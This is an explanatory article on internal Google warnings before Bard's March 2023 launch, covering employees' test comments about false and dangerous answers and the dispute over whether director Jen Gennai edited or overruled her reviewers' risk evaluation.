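# Internal warnings about Google's Bard before its March 2023 launch

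## Bard and how Google reviewed AI products in early 2023

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, four months after the start-up OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April two news organisations reported that people inside Google had warned against the release. They made three main claims. Employees who tried Bard in a company-wide test had called it unreliable and sometimes dangerous. Two of Google's reviewers had advised against the launch, and their director had altered or overruled their evaluation. Staff who worked on AI ethics had been told not to get in the way of generative AI, meaning products that write text or make images on request.

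The New York Times published first, in early April, with an article on both Google and Microsoft, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Bloomberg followed on 19 April with *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Love and Alba, 2023), which Insurance Journal reprinted the next day. Both articles reported the claim about the evaluation. The test comments and the instruction to ethics staff came from Bloomberg. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority, and the director, Jen Gennai, disputed the account of what she had done.

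### What Bard was and why it made things up

Bard ran on a reduced version of LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which Google had first shown two years earlier. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2023), introduced Bard to the public in *An important next step on our AI journey*. He wrote that Google chose the smaller model because it needed much less computing power, so more people could use it and send feedback.

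A language model is a program that engineers train on an enormous quantity of text, such as news articles and social media posts, until it can estimate which words are likely to come next. Google's launch post, by Hsiao and Collins (2023), *Try Bard and share your feedback*, compared it to a "prediction engine". The model takes the user's prompt and gives each possible next word a probability. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the same calculation on the slightly longer text, over and over until the answer is complete. It does not always pick the most probable word, because that makes for dull writing. For a prompt *p* and an answer made of the words *w₁, w₂, … wₙ*, the probability of the whole answer is

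P(w₁ | p) × P(w₂ | p, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | p, w₁, … wₙ₋₁).

Each factor in that product reflects which words tend to follow which, not whether the finished sentence is true. Often this doesn't matter, because a fact that thousands of writers have repeated is also a probable string of words. But where the training text has little on a subject, or where a false sentence closely resembles many true ones, the model can produce a falsehood just as fluently. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

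Hsiao and Collins, the two Google vice presidents who wrote the launch post, included their own example of a Bard error. When suggesting easy indoor plants, Bard gave the ZZ plant's scientific name as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. The wrong name looks right, so a reader who doesn't already know the correct one can't tell from the answer that it is wrong.

Some chatbots reduce the problem by looking things up. In his February post, Pichai promised that Bard would draw on information from the web. In March, Hsiao and Collins called it "a direct interface to an LLM" (a large language model) and pointed users to a "Google it" button to check answers. That left much of the checking to users, which is a reason to take complaints about dangerous advice more seriously than complaints about trivia, because someone who asks how to do something risky is poorly placed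 to notice a wrong answer.

### From ChatGPT to the April reports

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- December 2022: Google's leaders declare a "code red", and a project of roughly 100 days to build a rival begins.
- 6 February 2023: Pichai announces Bard and opens it to "trusted testers", people outside the company whom Google had invited to try it. They eventually numbered about 10,000 by Google's count.
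- 8 February: Reuters reports a factual error in Google's advertisement for Bard.
- February and March: Google employees try Bard in the company-wide test. Google called this a "dogfood", the industry's word for a company using its own product before its customers do.
- March: two reviewers submit their evaluation of Bard's risks.
- 21 March: Google opens Bard to some users in the United States and Britain, as Axios' *Google begins public testing of Bard chatbot* (2023) reported that day.
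- April: The New York Times and Bloomberg publish their reports.
- 8 February 2024: Google renames the chatbot Gemini, in a post by Hsiao (2024), *Bard becomes Gemini*.

The time pressure on Google was publicly known well before April. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, wrote about the "code red" on the day of the announcement. In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) had reported, citing The New York Times, that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms. The proposal doesn't establish that anybody cut Bard's review short, but it does show that Google was considering faster reviews before it publicly named Bard.

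An error in an advertisement gave the public its first reason to doubt Bard. In a short animation Google posted on Twitter, a user asked which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope might interest a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers credited the telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004, seventeen years before the Webb telescope's launch (Fortune, 2023). Reuters reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day as its shares fell by as much as 9% (Coulter and Bensinger, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*).

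The telescope error was only part of the reason for that fall. Google had also held a disappointing presentation the same morning, and the day before, Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT built in. For judging Bard's reliability, it matters more that the plausible but false claim appeared in an advertisement, whose text Google had chosen and presumably checked. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers.

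### The AI Principles and the people who applied them

Google already had a system for deciding whether an AI product was fit to release. The system resulted from employee protests in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's algorithms analysed drone footage. On 7 June that year, Pichai published the AI Principles, a set of rules on how Google would develop and use AI, as 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018) reported.

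The Principles consisted of seven objectives, including safety testing and the avoidance of unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google undertook not to pursue. Under the first objective, which Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reproduces in full, the company undertook to "strive to make high-quality and accurate information readily available using AI". The first exclusion covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, but it allowed Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm only if the company believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. So a finding that Bard sometimes gave dangerous answers would not, by itself, have put the product in breach. Somebody had to weigh the danger against the benefits, and the Principles did not specify who.

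In practice, the Responsible Innovation team made the first assessment. Gennai founded the team in 2018 after helping to write the Principles, according to her Google biography, *Jen Gennai*. In an account of the first six months, Google described a group of user researchers, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time, who handled initial assessments and day-to-day work.

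Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, describes how a review worked. It began when a team asked for advice or when reviewers picked a project from a list of upcoming papers and products. The reviewers identified which Principles applied, analysed the likely benefits and harms, consulted specialists in areas such as privacy and security, and looked at precedents. The next step was a decision on whether to pursue the project, followed by technical tests and changes to reduce the risks.

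By the year before Bard's launch, the review method had become more formal. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers were to consider "inherent" risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards, and the harm of *not* launching, such as when a medical tool goes unreleased. By this definition, a rare answer that could kill someone may be a larger risk than a common mistake in naming a plant. The formula doesn't settle a case like Bard's, though, because nobody knows before a release how often the public will ask the dangerous questions.

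The two documents differ on how much power the reviewers had. In the one-page summary, reviewers "decide whether to pursue or not pursue" a project, unless it might affect several products, in which case senior executives decide. In the 2022 report, they "provide launch guidance", which could mean approval, approval with recommendations, or a more thorough rework. Part of the later dispute over Bard was about whether the reviewers had the authority to recommend against a launch.

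Above them sat the Advanced Technology Review Council. In Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) the company described three tiers of review. The first consisted of specialists inside the product teams. The second included the Responsible Innovation team, along with separate committees for areas such as health and cloud computing. The council was the third, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives who took the hardest cases and set policy across products. These were people with products to ship as well as principles to uphold, so a case that reached them went to a body with a commercial stake in the answer. (Google also set up an outside advisory council in 2019 with a confusingly similar name, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The company had abandoned it by 4 April that year, and it played no part in Bard.)

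In 2021 the internal council decided that research on language models could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review. That requirement appears to have covered LaMDA, the model underneath Bard. LaMDA had gone through eleven reviews by the time of the 2022 report, some of them for AI Test Kitchen, a site where outsiders could try limited demonstrations. Those reviews came before Bard's announcement, and approval of a limited demonstration is little basis for judging a chatbot that will answer nearly anything.

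### What the reviewers had stopped before

Google's review process could keep products off the market. In 2018 the council backed a proposal from Google's cloud division not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until the company had worked through the policy questions. The Responsible Innovation team stopped the release of image generators and voice synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes, according to Dave's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Wired, January 2024).

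The best-documented case is Imagen, a model that generates images from text. Reviewers saw that letting it generate people without restriction could lead to deepfakes and demeaning stereotypes, so Google at first blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because rival models had no such limit. After researchers generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that existing software could detect and block the photorealistic ones, Google relaxed the rule for its own staff. But tests still showed a bias towards lighter skin and towards Western gender stereotypes in images of professions, and Google did not release the model to the public that year.

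Google faced similar pressures in 2022 with Imagen, a generative product with known faults. Competitors already offered something like it, but Google held it back. Google had also judged Meena, a chatbot it announced in 2020, too risky to release, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. However, by Google's own account, most reviews in 2022 ended in approval for launch, provided the product team followed the reviewers' suggestions. A recommendation to block Bard would therefore have been unusual, though not unheard of.

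In 2022, shortly before Bard, Google moved the team into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of its global affairs division. Google described the move as a way to centralise governance across its products. Dave reported that some members feared it would shift their work towards protecting Google and away from protecting consumers. This concern is anonymous and was published after the team's leader had left, and it doesn't show that the move changed how anyone reviewed Bard.

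The group was also small for a company of Google's size. Wired put it at about 30 people in the 2024 article and about a dozen in another article in 2025, though the two figures may count different people or dates. Either way, the reviewers had far more products than they could have examined closely. Google counted more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. Most teams were not required to ask for a review, according to Dave and to Love and Alba.

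### The kinds of evidence

What outsiders know about the warnings comes from six kinds of material, some more reliable than others. Bloomberg's reporters saw screenshots of messages that employees wrote about Bard. These preserve the exact words, but they may not be typical, because whoever leaked them chose which ones to leak. Most of what has been reported about the risk evaluation comes from anonymous accounts. Bloomberg's 18 sources were current and former Google workers, while the Times's 15 came from Google and Microsoft. How much trust these accounts deserve depends on what each person was in a position to see and whether the two outlets relied on the same people.

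The Times also reviewed a recording in which Gennai told her staff about a meeting of executives. The recording is good evidence of what she said, but it gives the executives' words only as she remembered them, and readers should ask what came before and after the quoted lines. When Gennai, Google's spokesman or a former employee makes a named statement, readers should check whether it answers the specific claim or a similar one that is easier to answer. Google's own documents describe procedure in detail, but readers should check when the company wrote them and whether they describe what happened or what was supposed to happen. Outside tests of Bard do not depend on anyone's account of events inside Google, but Google kept changing the product, so readers should first check which version the testers used, as well as how closely their questions resembled those of ordinary users.

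## What employees wrote when they tested Bard

Google began the company-wide test of Bard on Tuesday 14 February 2023, eight days after Pichai announced the chatbot and five weeks before the public could use it. Some employees had tried it earlier. In late January, CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* described a chatbot called "Apprentice Bard", built on LaMDA, and reported that Google had recently asked more employees to help test such products. Tech Wire Asia's *Google Bard* reported that Pichai then asked the whole company to try Bard "in the spirit of an internal hackathon". In mid-February, Google asked employees to spend a set number of hours testing it and gave them written instructions.

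### How the test worked

On the second day of the test, Pichai emailed all employees and asked each to spend two to four hours on Bard that week. In lines quoted by CMSWire, he asked them to "pressure test Bard" and "help us get it ready for launch". He was seeking help with a launch he already planned, and in those lines he didn't ask whether it should go ahead. According to Business Insider, thousands of people inside and outside the company were already judging Bard's answers for quality, safety and "groundedness", meaning agreement with real-world information. In his public announcement, Pichai had promised that Bard would meet a high bar on all three.

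Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of Google's search engine, sent employees the detailed instructions. Entrepreneur's *Google Employees Have to Fix Bard’s Bad Responses After ‘Botched’ Rollout* dated his email to the same Wednesday as Pichai's. Raghavan attached a page of dos and don'ts, which CNBC obtained and 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers* summarised. Employees were to ask Bard questions and rewrite any wrong answers on subjects they understood well.

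The new answer had to be polite, casual and in the first person, with a neutral tone and no opinions. Goodwin's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot* reports that employees were not to make presumptions about people based on race, nationality, religion and similar categories, and were not to describe Bard as a person or suggest that it had feelings. If Bard gave legal, medical or financial advice, or produced something hateful or abusive, they were to click "thumbs down" without rewriting the answer.

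A rewritten answer gives engineers a question paired with a good response, and they usually use such pairs to train the model so that the good response becomes more probable when someone asks that question. A thumbs-down marks an answer as bad without supplying a better one. It makes sense to keep a programmer's medical advice out of the training material, but the reported list of sensitive subjects did not include flying or diving, where a wrong answer can also kill someone. An employee who knew about diving and saw a dangerous answer would presumably have rewritten it like any other mistake.

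Employees who rewrote Bard's answers could earn a badge for their internal profile, and the ten most active contributors in Raghavan's own part of the company would get to give him feedback directly. He told staff that their participation would speed up the model's training and test its "load capacity", meaning how many users it could serve at once. Neither aim required measuring how often Bard went wrong, which limits what anyone can conclude from the comments that later leaked.

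Wired reported in 2025 that Google also moved some contractors onto testing Bard. It is unclear how carefully they worked at that stage. A Bloomberg investigation in July 2023 covered contractors who rated Bard's answers after the launch. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that they sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer and that their guidelines said they did not need to do a rigorous fact check, even though one training example involved the dosage of a medicine. The employees had a stricter rule, at least on paper, because Google asked them to correct only answers on topics they knew about.

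On launch day Pichai thanked "the 80,000 Googlers who have helped test it" in a memo that CNBC obtained and Newsio republished in full. He also mentioned the 10,000 trusted testers from a variety of backgrounds. CNBC had reported that Google's job cuts in January 2023 affected 12,000 people, or 6% of the workforce, which implies that about 188,000 remained and that roughly two in five of them took part. If each had spent the two to four hours that Pichai wanted, the test would have taken 160,000 to 320,000 hours in total. But Pichai didn't say in the memo how much time anyone spent, and the 80,000 may well include people who typed a single question.

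### The comments that leaked

Bloomberg published the harshest comments in April, in an article that Insurance Journal reprinted. One employee concluded that Bard was "a pathological liar", and another called it "cringe-worthy". An employee who had asked how to land a plane wrote that Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another wrote that it gave answers about scuba diving "which would likely result in serious injury or death". In the statement Bloomberg printed, Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, did not dispute that the screenshots were genuine.

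The first two comments are judgments that could mean many things. "Pathological liar" presumably refers to hallucinations, but "cringe-worthy" might refer to something as minor as Bard's jokes.

The remarks on flying and diving are more useful because each specifies a subject and a consequence. But Bloomberg printed neither the questions nor Bard's answers, so an outside pilot or diving instructor can't check whether the employees were right. Bloomberg also doesn't say whether the employees were pilots or divers. Google had asked people to correct answers on subjects they understood, which is a limited reason to think these employees knew the subjects.

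The diving complaint seems to me more serious in practice than the plane complaint, though the plane is more dramatic. Hardly anyone will ever have to land a plane with a chatbot's help, but amateur divers plan their own dives, and one might easily ask Bard how fast to come up or how long to wait before flying home. Google's definition of risk counted frequency as well as severity, so the diving questions could carry the larger risk.

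The bluntest warning was a message that an employee posted to an internal group in February: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, less than 4% of Google's workforce. Bloomberg reported that many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or even "egregiously wrong" on simple factual questions, but it didn't give a count. Some of those who agreed may still have wanted Google to release Bard with a warning label.

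Bloomberg dated the message to February without giving the day, so it came at least three weeks before the launch and possibly before the company-wide test began.

Others at the company shared the author's doubts. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that same month that Google had hesitated to put Bard into a product because it was not "really ready", according to Business Insider. In March Google's two reviewers came to a similar conclusion, according to the New York Times article in Communications Today. These people held very different jobs and probably saw different evidence. Hennessy's remark also shows that someone at the top of the company could say publicly that Bard needed more work.

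### Employees who saw it differently

Not everyone who used Bard inside Google thought it was dangerous. A former employee told Wired that its outputs were "just dumb", which suggests a product more likely to embarrass Google than to hurt anyone. The disagreement may come from what each person asked, since a bad answer about decompression could injure someone in a way that a bad poem or party idea would not.

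Early prototypes also relied on racial stereotypes. Google had clearly anticipated this problem, since Raghavan's rules told employees to keep such presumptions out of the answers they wrote. Stereotypes in the prototypes don't establish what Bard produced in March, but they do show that an employee could have had good reason to object to Bard without finding a factual mistake.

Other employees told Bloomberg that they believed Google had run sufficient safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Some in the company thought Google should release new technology as soon as possible because public feedback would improve it faster. Insurance Journal includes both views, well below the alarming quotations. Bloomberg didn't name or count the employees on either side, so people outside Google can't tell which opinion was more common.

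An Associated Press review gives some outside support to the claim that Bard was safer. The reporter, who tried Bard that March, found none of the disturbing behaviour recently seen in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had compared another AP reporter to Hitler and urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife (Fortune, 2023). Being safer than Bing was a low standard at the time, and the reporter was describing Bard's manner. A calm and courteous chatbot can still give a diver fatal advice, so the reporter and the alarmed employees may all have been right.

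A member of the Bard team later described its first prompts similarly in an interview with First Round Review, recalling the team's reaction on seeing that "these things can really get it wrong". He said it made sense for an early version to refuse questions such as how to commit a crime. Refusing works when the request itself is a warning sign, but it helps much less with questions about diving, because the person asking has an innocent purpose and the danger lies in the answer.

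The all-hands meeting of 2 March, halfway through the test, is a better guide to common opinion. Employees submitted questions through an internal forum called Dory and rated one another's, so the top-rated questions had support from more people than those who wrote them. Elias (2023) reported in the CNBC article *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* that most of these questions were about Bard. One employee pointed out that Bard and ChatGPT were "large language models, not knowledge models", good at sounding human but bad at sticking to facts, and asked why Google wanted to apply them to search first.

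Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, answered that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative companion, but conceded that Google couldn't stop people from using it like search. In another highly rated question, an employee asked Pichai what else Bard was for, since he had asked staff to help by rewriting answers with factual information. Pichai replied that the product was experimental and that acknowledging its limitations was important. In a third comment, an employee called the launch of AI products "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", and Pichai said he disagreed with the premise.

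The questions that Elias quoted from the meeting suggest that doubts about Bard's accuracy and purpose were widespread among employees, which the leaked screenshots cannot establish. None of the questions mentions injury or death, so the meeting provides no evidence about whether many employees also thought Bard was dangerous.

### The layoffs

Employees also had reason to be angry with Pichai about the 12,000 job cuts Google had announced in January, less than a month before he asked the remaining staff to spend several hours testing Bard. They were already criticizing the layoffs and the Bard launch together before the company-wide test started. On 10 February, CNBC reported on Memegen, an internal site where employees post jokes about the company, in an article that Newsio (2023) republished. In one popular post, an employee told Pichai that "the Bard launch and the layoffs were rushed,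 botched, and myopic". In another, an employee wrote that firing 12,000 people had raised the share price by 3% and that one rushed presentation had cut it by 8%.

Most of the people who wrote these posts had probably never used Bard. They were responding to the announcement and to the telescope error in the advertisement, though their posts are sometimes grouped with the test comments.

Some employees used the test to complain about layoffs. Maxwell and Langley (2023), in *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs*, reviewed several of the exchanges for Business Insider. One employee described an IT company that had laid off 12,000 people and whose chief executive then sent a cheerful email asking the remaining staff to play with its chatbot. The employee asked whether this was appropriate, and Bard said it was not. Another asked whether Google should fire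 people by email without a thank you, and Bard said no. When asked for a joke about layoffs at Google, Bard said it would tell one but was afraid of not having a job the next day.

I would discount some of these warnings for resentment more than others. Resentment could easily push someone from calling Bard "unreliable" to calling it "worse than useless", or make a colleague more inclined to agree with a post attacking a project that Pichai was promoting. It is a poor explanation for a specific claim about scuba diving, because even if an employee exaggerated how dangerous an answer was, or went looking for a bad one out of spite, Bard would still have had to produce it.

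The surviving messages may also understate employees' concern, because some people may have felt pressure to keep quiet. Several employees told Bloomberg that Google had restricted the mailing lists and channels where staff used to voice doubts, officially to reduce toxicity. Google had also just cut 12,000 jobs, which gave the remaining employees a reason not to criticize the company's top priority under their own names.

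### How often Bard failed

A screenshot of a bad answer proves that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. A test this large would have produced alarming screenshots at almost any level of reliability.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 80,000 testers asked Bard 20 questions. That makes 1.6 million answers. If 0.1% of them were dangerous, the testers would have collected 1,600 alarming cases. Only the number of testers comes from Google here; the rest is invented to show the arithmetic. With the same 1.6 million answers, other rates would give these totals:

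| Hypothetical share of answers that are dangerous | Expected number of dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 16,000 |

The two complaints about planes and scuba diving are compatible with every row. Even in the first row, the testers would have seen about 16 dangerous answers, easily enough for two to reach a reporter. A Bard that failed a thousand times more often could have led to the same article. Employees were also looking for errors and could earn a badge for correcting them, so they probably asked harder questions than a member of the public asking for birthday party ideas.

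However, a low average wouldn't show that Bard was safe. If only 1% of the 1.6 million questions, or 16,000, concerned activities that can kill people, and Bard gave dangerous advice in one of every ten of those, the total would again be 1,600 and the overall rate 0.1%. But a diver who relied on Bard would face a one-in-ten chance of dangerous advice, and the overall rate wouldn't reveal this because it would also count all the harmless questions about things like poems and packing lists.

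The complaint about landing a plane is weak evidence of such clustering. According to Bloomberg's paraphrase, Bard gave the fatal advice "regularly". Errors scattered at random across 1.6 million answers would rarely reach the same person on the same subject repeatedly. If "regularly" is accurate, this employee had found a subject on which Bard was consistently bad, so I think it is the most informative word in the leaked comments. But it is secondhand, and nobody has said how many times the employee asked.

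To measure how often Bard gave bad answers, Google would have needed a fixed list of questions, including many on risky subjects, and qualified people to judge every answer. It may have done this. Pichai's memo gives the number of testers but not how many questions they asked or how many bad answers they found.

### Whether the test fixed the problems

Google kept changing Bard while employees were commenting on it, since it was collecting their rewritten answers for that purpose. At the March meeting, Elias heard Krawczyk describe two additions, an internal feature called "Search It" and a tab for viewing other drafts of an answer. The public version had close equivalents of both. Hsiao and Collins explained that it also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep Bard on topic. Employees started testing a larger model, nicknamed "Big Bard", in mid-March, according to iiab.live's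 *Bard (chatbot)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. A complaint from February may therefore concern a fault that Google had fixed by 21 March, and one from the week before the launch may concern a different model from the one the public got.

Correcting a model by example has limits, however. A better answer to one question about diving makes good answers to similar questions more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and the public will phrase questions in ways that no tester thought of. Five weeks of testing by 80,000 people, with explicit instructions to keep opinions out, did not ensure that Bard followed Raghavan's rule about neutrality. On the day Bard opened, the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong asked it which side it took in the Justice Department's antitrust lawsuit against Google. Its answer sided with the government and expressed hope that the court would break up Google's monopoly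 (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). A Google spokesperson said that Bard should not endorse a viewpoint on subjective topics.

Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees in the launch memo that "things will go wrong" and argued that public feedback was critical to improving Bard. In an April interview recounted by Murray (2023), he said that hallucinations were "expected" and that nobody in the field had solved the problem. He and Google's angriest testers therefore agreed that Bard would state falsehoods with confidence, but they disagreed about whether a company should release such a product with a warning and repair it in public. Pichai's approach seems reasonable to me when the error is a wrong plant name, but it is harder to defend for diving advice, where an error could injure or kill the user before they can report it.

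### Doubts after the launch

Some people building Bard were still expressing doubts months later. In October 2023, Bloomberg published an article by Alba (2023), which Fortune republished as *Google insiders are slamming Bard for not being worth it*. The article drew on dozens of messages from a group on the chat platform Discord, to which Google had invited heavy users of Bard that July. Two participants had shared details of the discussions with Bloomberg.

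Dominik Rabiej, a senior product manager for Bard, wrote in July that his rule of thumb was "not to trust LLM output unless I can independently verify it". He added that he would like to get Bard to the point where people could trust it, but it wasn't there yet. He suggested using it only for creative work and brainstorming, or for programming, where the user soon finds out whether the code runs. In August, Cathy Pearl, who led work on Bard's user experience, asked what language models were "truly useful for" and said that was still to be determined.

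These messages are stronger evidence than the April screenshots because the employees who wrote them are identified by name and job and knew the product from the inside. They were also writing in front of customers, which gave them good reason to be tactful. Rabiej's advice closely resembles an anonymous employee's objection at the March meeting that a system built to generate text is a poor source of facts, but Rabiej was responsible for the product.

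But the headline is stronger than the messages. Almost 9,000 people belonged to the group, most of them enthusiasts from outside Google, and Alba reported that most of the discussion was cheerleading. The Google employees she quoted were not all negative. Tris Warkentin, a director of product management, said that reducing hallucinations was one of the team's key measures of success and that Bard had improved "quite a bit since launch". A designer who was generally negative about the effects of generative AI thought it could do real good in education. Google called the debate a "routine and unsurprising" part of developing a product, which strikes me as fair, since it would be more worrying if engineers never discussed their product's weaknesses.

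By then Google had also changed Bard, replacing its underlying model with the newer PaLM 2 in May and connecting it to services such as Gmail and Maps in September. When users asked whether Bard might invent things while summarising their emails, its official Discord account replied that Google had tried to make this rare but that "it could happen". Doubts about accuracy had evidently persisted after the February model was replaced and the anger of that winter had faded. In the messages that Bloomberg quoted, nobody repeated the complaints about lethal advice, and neither Rabiej nor Pearl said that Google should have withheld Bard in March.

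## The risk evaluation and the dispute over who changed it

Most of the employees who complained about Bard in February 2023 had other jobs and tried it because Pichai had asked them to. Two people on Google's Responsible Innovation team were assigned to assess its risks, and they submitted their evaluation in March, shortly before the launch. According to The New York Times, they recommended blocking the release, and their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added risks to the list, and that the decision to launch was not hers alone.

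### What happened in March

Gennai confirmed much of the sequence when reporters asked her about it, so the order of events is fairly clear:

1. Two members of the Responsible Innovation team assessed Bard and wrote up its risks.
2. In their evaluation they advised against releasing it, according to the anonymous sources of both the Times and Bloomberg.
3. Gennai changed the document.
4. She sent the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business.
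5. Those leaders approved a limited launch with conditions.
6. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

Neither outlet gave the day the reviewers submitted their evaluation, but it was in March, so less than three weeks passed between the submission and the launch. The disagreement is mostly about how Gennai changed the document and whether the reviewers should have advised on the launch at all.

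### Removing advice and overruling it

The Times reported that Gennai edited the evaluation. According to Schoon's 9to5Google article, *Googlers say Bard AI is 'useless'*, Bloomberg reported that Gennai overruled the evaluation, which had found that Bard was not ready for launch. HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless* repeats the reviewers' reason, which was that Bard could cause harm.

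The two reports' verbs have different implications for what the senior leaders could have known. A director who overrules her staff may still pass on their advice and explain why she disagrees, so the leaders can consider both views. But if she deletes the advice first, the leaders may approve the launch without knowing that the people who examined the product wanted to stop it. Bloomberg's wording fits either possibility, while the Times's points to deletion, although somebody could still have told the leaders about the advice in a meeting or an email.

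Other outlets made the story less clear. SiliconANGLE (2023) wrote on 19 April that employees had taken their concerns to an internal safety team and that "the company" had apparently overruled a risk evaluation. This conflates the messages from employees who had tried Bard with the evaluation by the two reviewers, and it attributes the overruling to Google as a whole instead of Gennai. Endicott, in *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, named Gennai as the person who overruled her team, then described the decision as one she made with senior leaders. All four articles rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

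### Gennai's replies

Gennai told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in their evaluation and added risks and harms for Google to consider.

She told Bloomberg that the decision was not solely hers. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and escalated the analysis to the senior leaders, who judged it appropriate to go ahead with what Endicott quotes as a "limited experimental launch with continuing pre-training, enhanced guardrails, and appropriate disclaimers".

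Gennai did not deny in either reply that the reviewers had advised against the launch, and her point that they had exceeded their role would make little sense if they hadn't. She also did not deny changing the document, but she disputed what the changes amounted to.

Her claim to have added risks sounds like a contradiction of the Times, but both accounts can be true. Under Google's formula for risk, a longer list can still have a lower total. Suppose the reviewers had listed a single risk, dangerous advice, and given it a magnitude of 100. Suppose they also assumed that one answer in ten would be dangerous and that the public would ask 1,000 such questions a day:

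100 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10,000

Gennai might then have pointed out that Google would admit only a fifth as many users at first, and that a newer version of Bard made the mistake half as often:

100 × 0.05 × 200 = 1,000

If she also added three new risks worth 500 each, the evaluation would list four risks instead of one, but its total score would be 2,500, three quarters lower than the original. A reviewer could fairly complain that she had played down the danger, though she would be right to reply that she had added risks to the list.

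All of these numbers are invented. What matters most is whether her corrections were right, and she didn't say publicly which assumptions she thought were wrong. A mistaken estimate of the number of users would be easy to check, but how badly a chatbot's advice might hurt someone would be a matter of judgment, on which the reviewers had as much claim to be heard as their director.

Correcting the analysis doesn't explain the missing recommendation, though. Gennai could have fixed every wrong assumption and kept the reviewers' advice, or asked them whether the corrections had changed their minds. Her justification for removing the advice depends on her other argument, that recommendations on whether to proceed didn't belong in the document.

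Not all of the leaders' conditions would have helped the first users. "Continuing" pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, mainly improves later versions. Guardrails, the filters and rules that stop a chatbot from giving certain answers, can prevent harm from the first day if they work. A disclaimer warns readers but doesn't change the answer. Whether these measures addressed the reviewers' objections depends on what the objections were.

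### The accounts from 2024 and 2025

An anonymous former employee gave a harsher version in 2024, in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. According to this person, the experts who reviewed Bard called it unsafe and said Google should not turn it on, but Gennai edited their responses and passed the product up to the company's leadership anyway.

Fox Business also reported Gennai's defence that Bard was a preview product and that the usual review steps did not apply to demos, but did not say when or to whom she gave it. She had told the Times something similar a year earlier. The former employee dismissed the defence with an obscenity.

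According to the same former employee, Google assigned reviews through a system called Case Assessment and Operation Sync, or CHAOS, in which staff looked at submissions and allocated them to colleagues. It was an online form with no alerts, so a request could wait for weeks with someone who was out of the office. Reviewers had no deadline unless somebody specified that a product was about to launch. Many reviewers had no background in AI or any technical field, the former employee said, and department heads could change who did the reviews.

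Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* had described a more orderly process, in which reviewers carried out a structured assessment and drew on lessons from thousands of earlier reviews. The two descriptions could both be accurate, because a review can be methodical once somebody opens the request even if the system for assigning requests is poor.

If the former employee is right about the reviewers' backgrounds, Gennai's defence is somewhat stronger. People who didn't understand how a language model worked could easily have made the "inaccurate assumptions" that she said she corrected. But a reviewer doesn't need to understand the mathematics of a model to see that its answers are dangerous. Fox Business did not report whether the two people who assessed Bard had technical training.

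Some employees, worried by early results, also wanted to inspect Bard's training data and its embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words and their relations. One proposed building a tool to find out what the model had learned. The former employee said Google refused because it was losing to ChatGPT and had to get to market.

Requests to look at data were normal in Google's reviews. The company's 2022 progress report describes the review of a dataset for measuring gender bias in translation. Reviewers and testers examined the researchers' reasons for using Wikipedia biographies, the balance between men and women, and the inclusion of people from 90 countries. Bard's training text was far too large to check with the same care in a few weeks, but reviewers could have checked a sample. The former employee said the request was refused for a commercial reason.

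The former employee also said that after the Responsible Innovation team moved into Google's compliance office, the risk assessment shifted from how a model might affect users to what business risk it posed for Google. In the 2022 report, Google confirmed that it had updated the framework that year, drawing on the company's general methods for managing business risk. But Google also wrote that reviews gave priority to the effects of AI on people. These statements support the claim that the method changed, but they don't show whether reviewers in practice started to put the company first.

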